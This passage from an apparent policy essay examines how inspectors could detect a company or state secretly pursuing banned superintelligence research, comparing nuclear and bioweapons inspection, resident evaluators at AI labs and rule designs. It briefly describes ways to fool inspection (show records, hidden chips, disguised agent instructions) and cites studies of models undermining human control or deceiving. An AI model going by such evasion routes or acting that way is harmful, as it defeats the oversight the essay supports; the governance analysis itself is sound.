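The forecasts and the missing cost figures are evidence against the explanation that the research is meant to make the service cheaper. The choice of tests is evidence against the explanation that it is meant for a special product. The experiments hardly help to distinguish between estimating a threat, keeping an option open and running a secret project, because all three need the same research. A government client would support the threat estimate. Only the request for thousands of chips distinguishes an open option from a secret project, and that evidence comes from the company's dealings with another team rather than from its experiments.

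Without that request, inspectors could reasonably report that the work did not fit the company's permission, but they could not say whether the company had decided to break the ban or was hedging.

None of the ratings is "impossible", because almost any AI experiment could serve almost any purpose if it were badly planned. The company could also prepare for inspection by recording some serving costs for show, which would take little effort. Putting the new method into a product that customers use would take much more, and inspectors should give more weight to evidence that would have taken more effort to fake.

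### Differences that make the problem harder

AI has no equivalent of fissile material. Inspectors can count chips, but a chip used for one experiment can do something else the next day. Research results are even harder to account for, because an algorithm can be a few lines of code, and copying it doesn't leave a shortfall the way stealing uranium does.

Small experiments would also escape much of the proposed monitoring. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They designed them for operations using thousands of chips for months. In the invented laboratory, inspectors would probably have to learn about the twelve chips from a person.

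Hedging is difficult to recognise in AI research because profit could explain every step a company takes short of a forbidden system. Iran had no ordinary market for uranium enriched to 60%, so its growing stockpile needed another explanation. An AI company that stops just short of a forbidden system can sell what it has built. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

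Using AI agents would mean fewer witnesses and might make it unclear whose aim an experiment served. If a manager tells an agent to reduce costs and it starts looking for better training methods, nobody may have decided to do forbidden research. As in South Korea, inspectors could learn more by asking who used the results. If the agent ran on monitored chips, they could also read the manager's instructions. Scher suggests screening such exchanges automatically but warns that users may disguise them. Agents run on a few hidden chips would not be screened at all.

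Detecting a superintelligence aim could be easier or harder when the developer is a company instead of a state. A government can search a company's offices and make its staff testify, which the IAEA could not do to Syria. But if the government secretly supports the company's project, foreign inspectors are in effect investigating a state.

Inspectors would also have fewer places to search, at least at first, because frontier training still takes thousands of expensive chips. Unlike the inspectors who missed Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, those enforcing a ban would already know where the main AI laboratories are. They could station people inside these laboratories, where most of the expertise is now, though this knowledge would not help them find a secret national project.

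### Resident evaluators

The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similar auditors for AI laboratories. Two companies began a voluntary version in late 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to its own employees' and compared the team to the resident examiners in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. To study how much AI was speeding up research, METR interviewed staff and saw figures on training computation, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The work took just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its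 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Inspectors enforcing a ban would want much the same material. The forecasts could be especially useful, because a detailed forecast for a model the company is banned from training would suggest somebody planned to train it. Resident inspectors might also hear why a team started a project before anyone had a reason to invent an explanation, whereas IAEA inspectors usually heard a government's account years later.

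The current evaluators at OpenAI have assignments other than determining what the company intends to build. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce are both investigating the models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

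OpenAI's arrangement is also narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He spoke of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the pledge.

Evaluators who depend on a company's consent have reason to avoid upsetting it. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships had influenced its procedures, including an option for companies to withdraw silently. A treaty could remove that problem by making access compulsory. It might also reduce the need for redactions. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors,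 but inspectors could share such evidence confidentially with a treaty body.

Embedded evaluators would need rules about what to examine. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### A list of activities or a test of justification

Governments could avoid many arguments about motive by listing restricted activities, as negotiators did in Section T of the 2015 Iran deal. An AI list might ban research on disguising training runs and require approval before anyone compares training methods across several model sizes. The hypothetical laboratory would then have broken the rules by not seeking approval, whatever it wanted the results for.

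But lists go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed limit on computation obsolete, and suggest that experts revise it regularly. A list of research methods would probably become outdated even faster, because someone would have to describe each new method before governments could restrict it. Cheats might also learn from the published descriptions which methods were worth trying.

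The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention instead forbids states to develop or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording covers dangerous organisms without naming each one, including those that nobody had discovered or made when it was written. For AI, the "type" could be the kind of experiment and the "quantity" the amount of computation or the number of trials.

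Suppose the invented laboratory spends $100 million a year on serving its models. Experiments that cost $2 million and could reduce the bill by 5% would pay for themselves in less than five months. If the laboratory spent $40 million looking for the same saving, it would need eight years to recover the money, and inspectors could fairly ask what else it expected to gain.

This works only if the permitted purpose is narrow. A vaccine laboratory needs a limited amount of a dangerous germ, but a company can always earn more from a better model, so "commercial use" would justify almost any amount of AI research. If companies were permitted only to serve existing models, they could not justify research by the prospect of selling a more capable one.

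The biological convention also shows that a good definition achieves little without inspectors. It created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar test of types and quantities, but it also lists particular chemicals and has inspectors who check declarations.

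AI rules could combine the two methods in the same way. Governments would list the activities they can describe in advance and require laboratories to justify other research that might improve general-purpose models. A laboratory that could not justify its experiments would be in breach, even if inspectors never learned their purpose.
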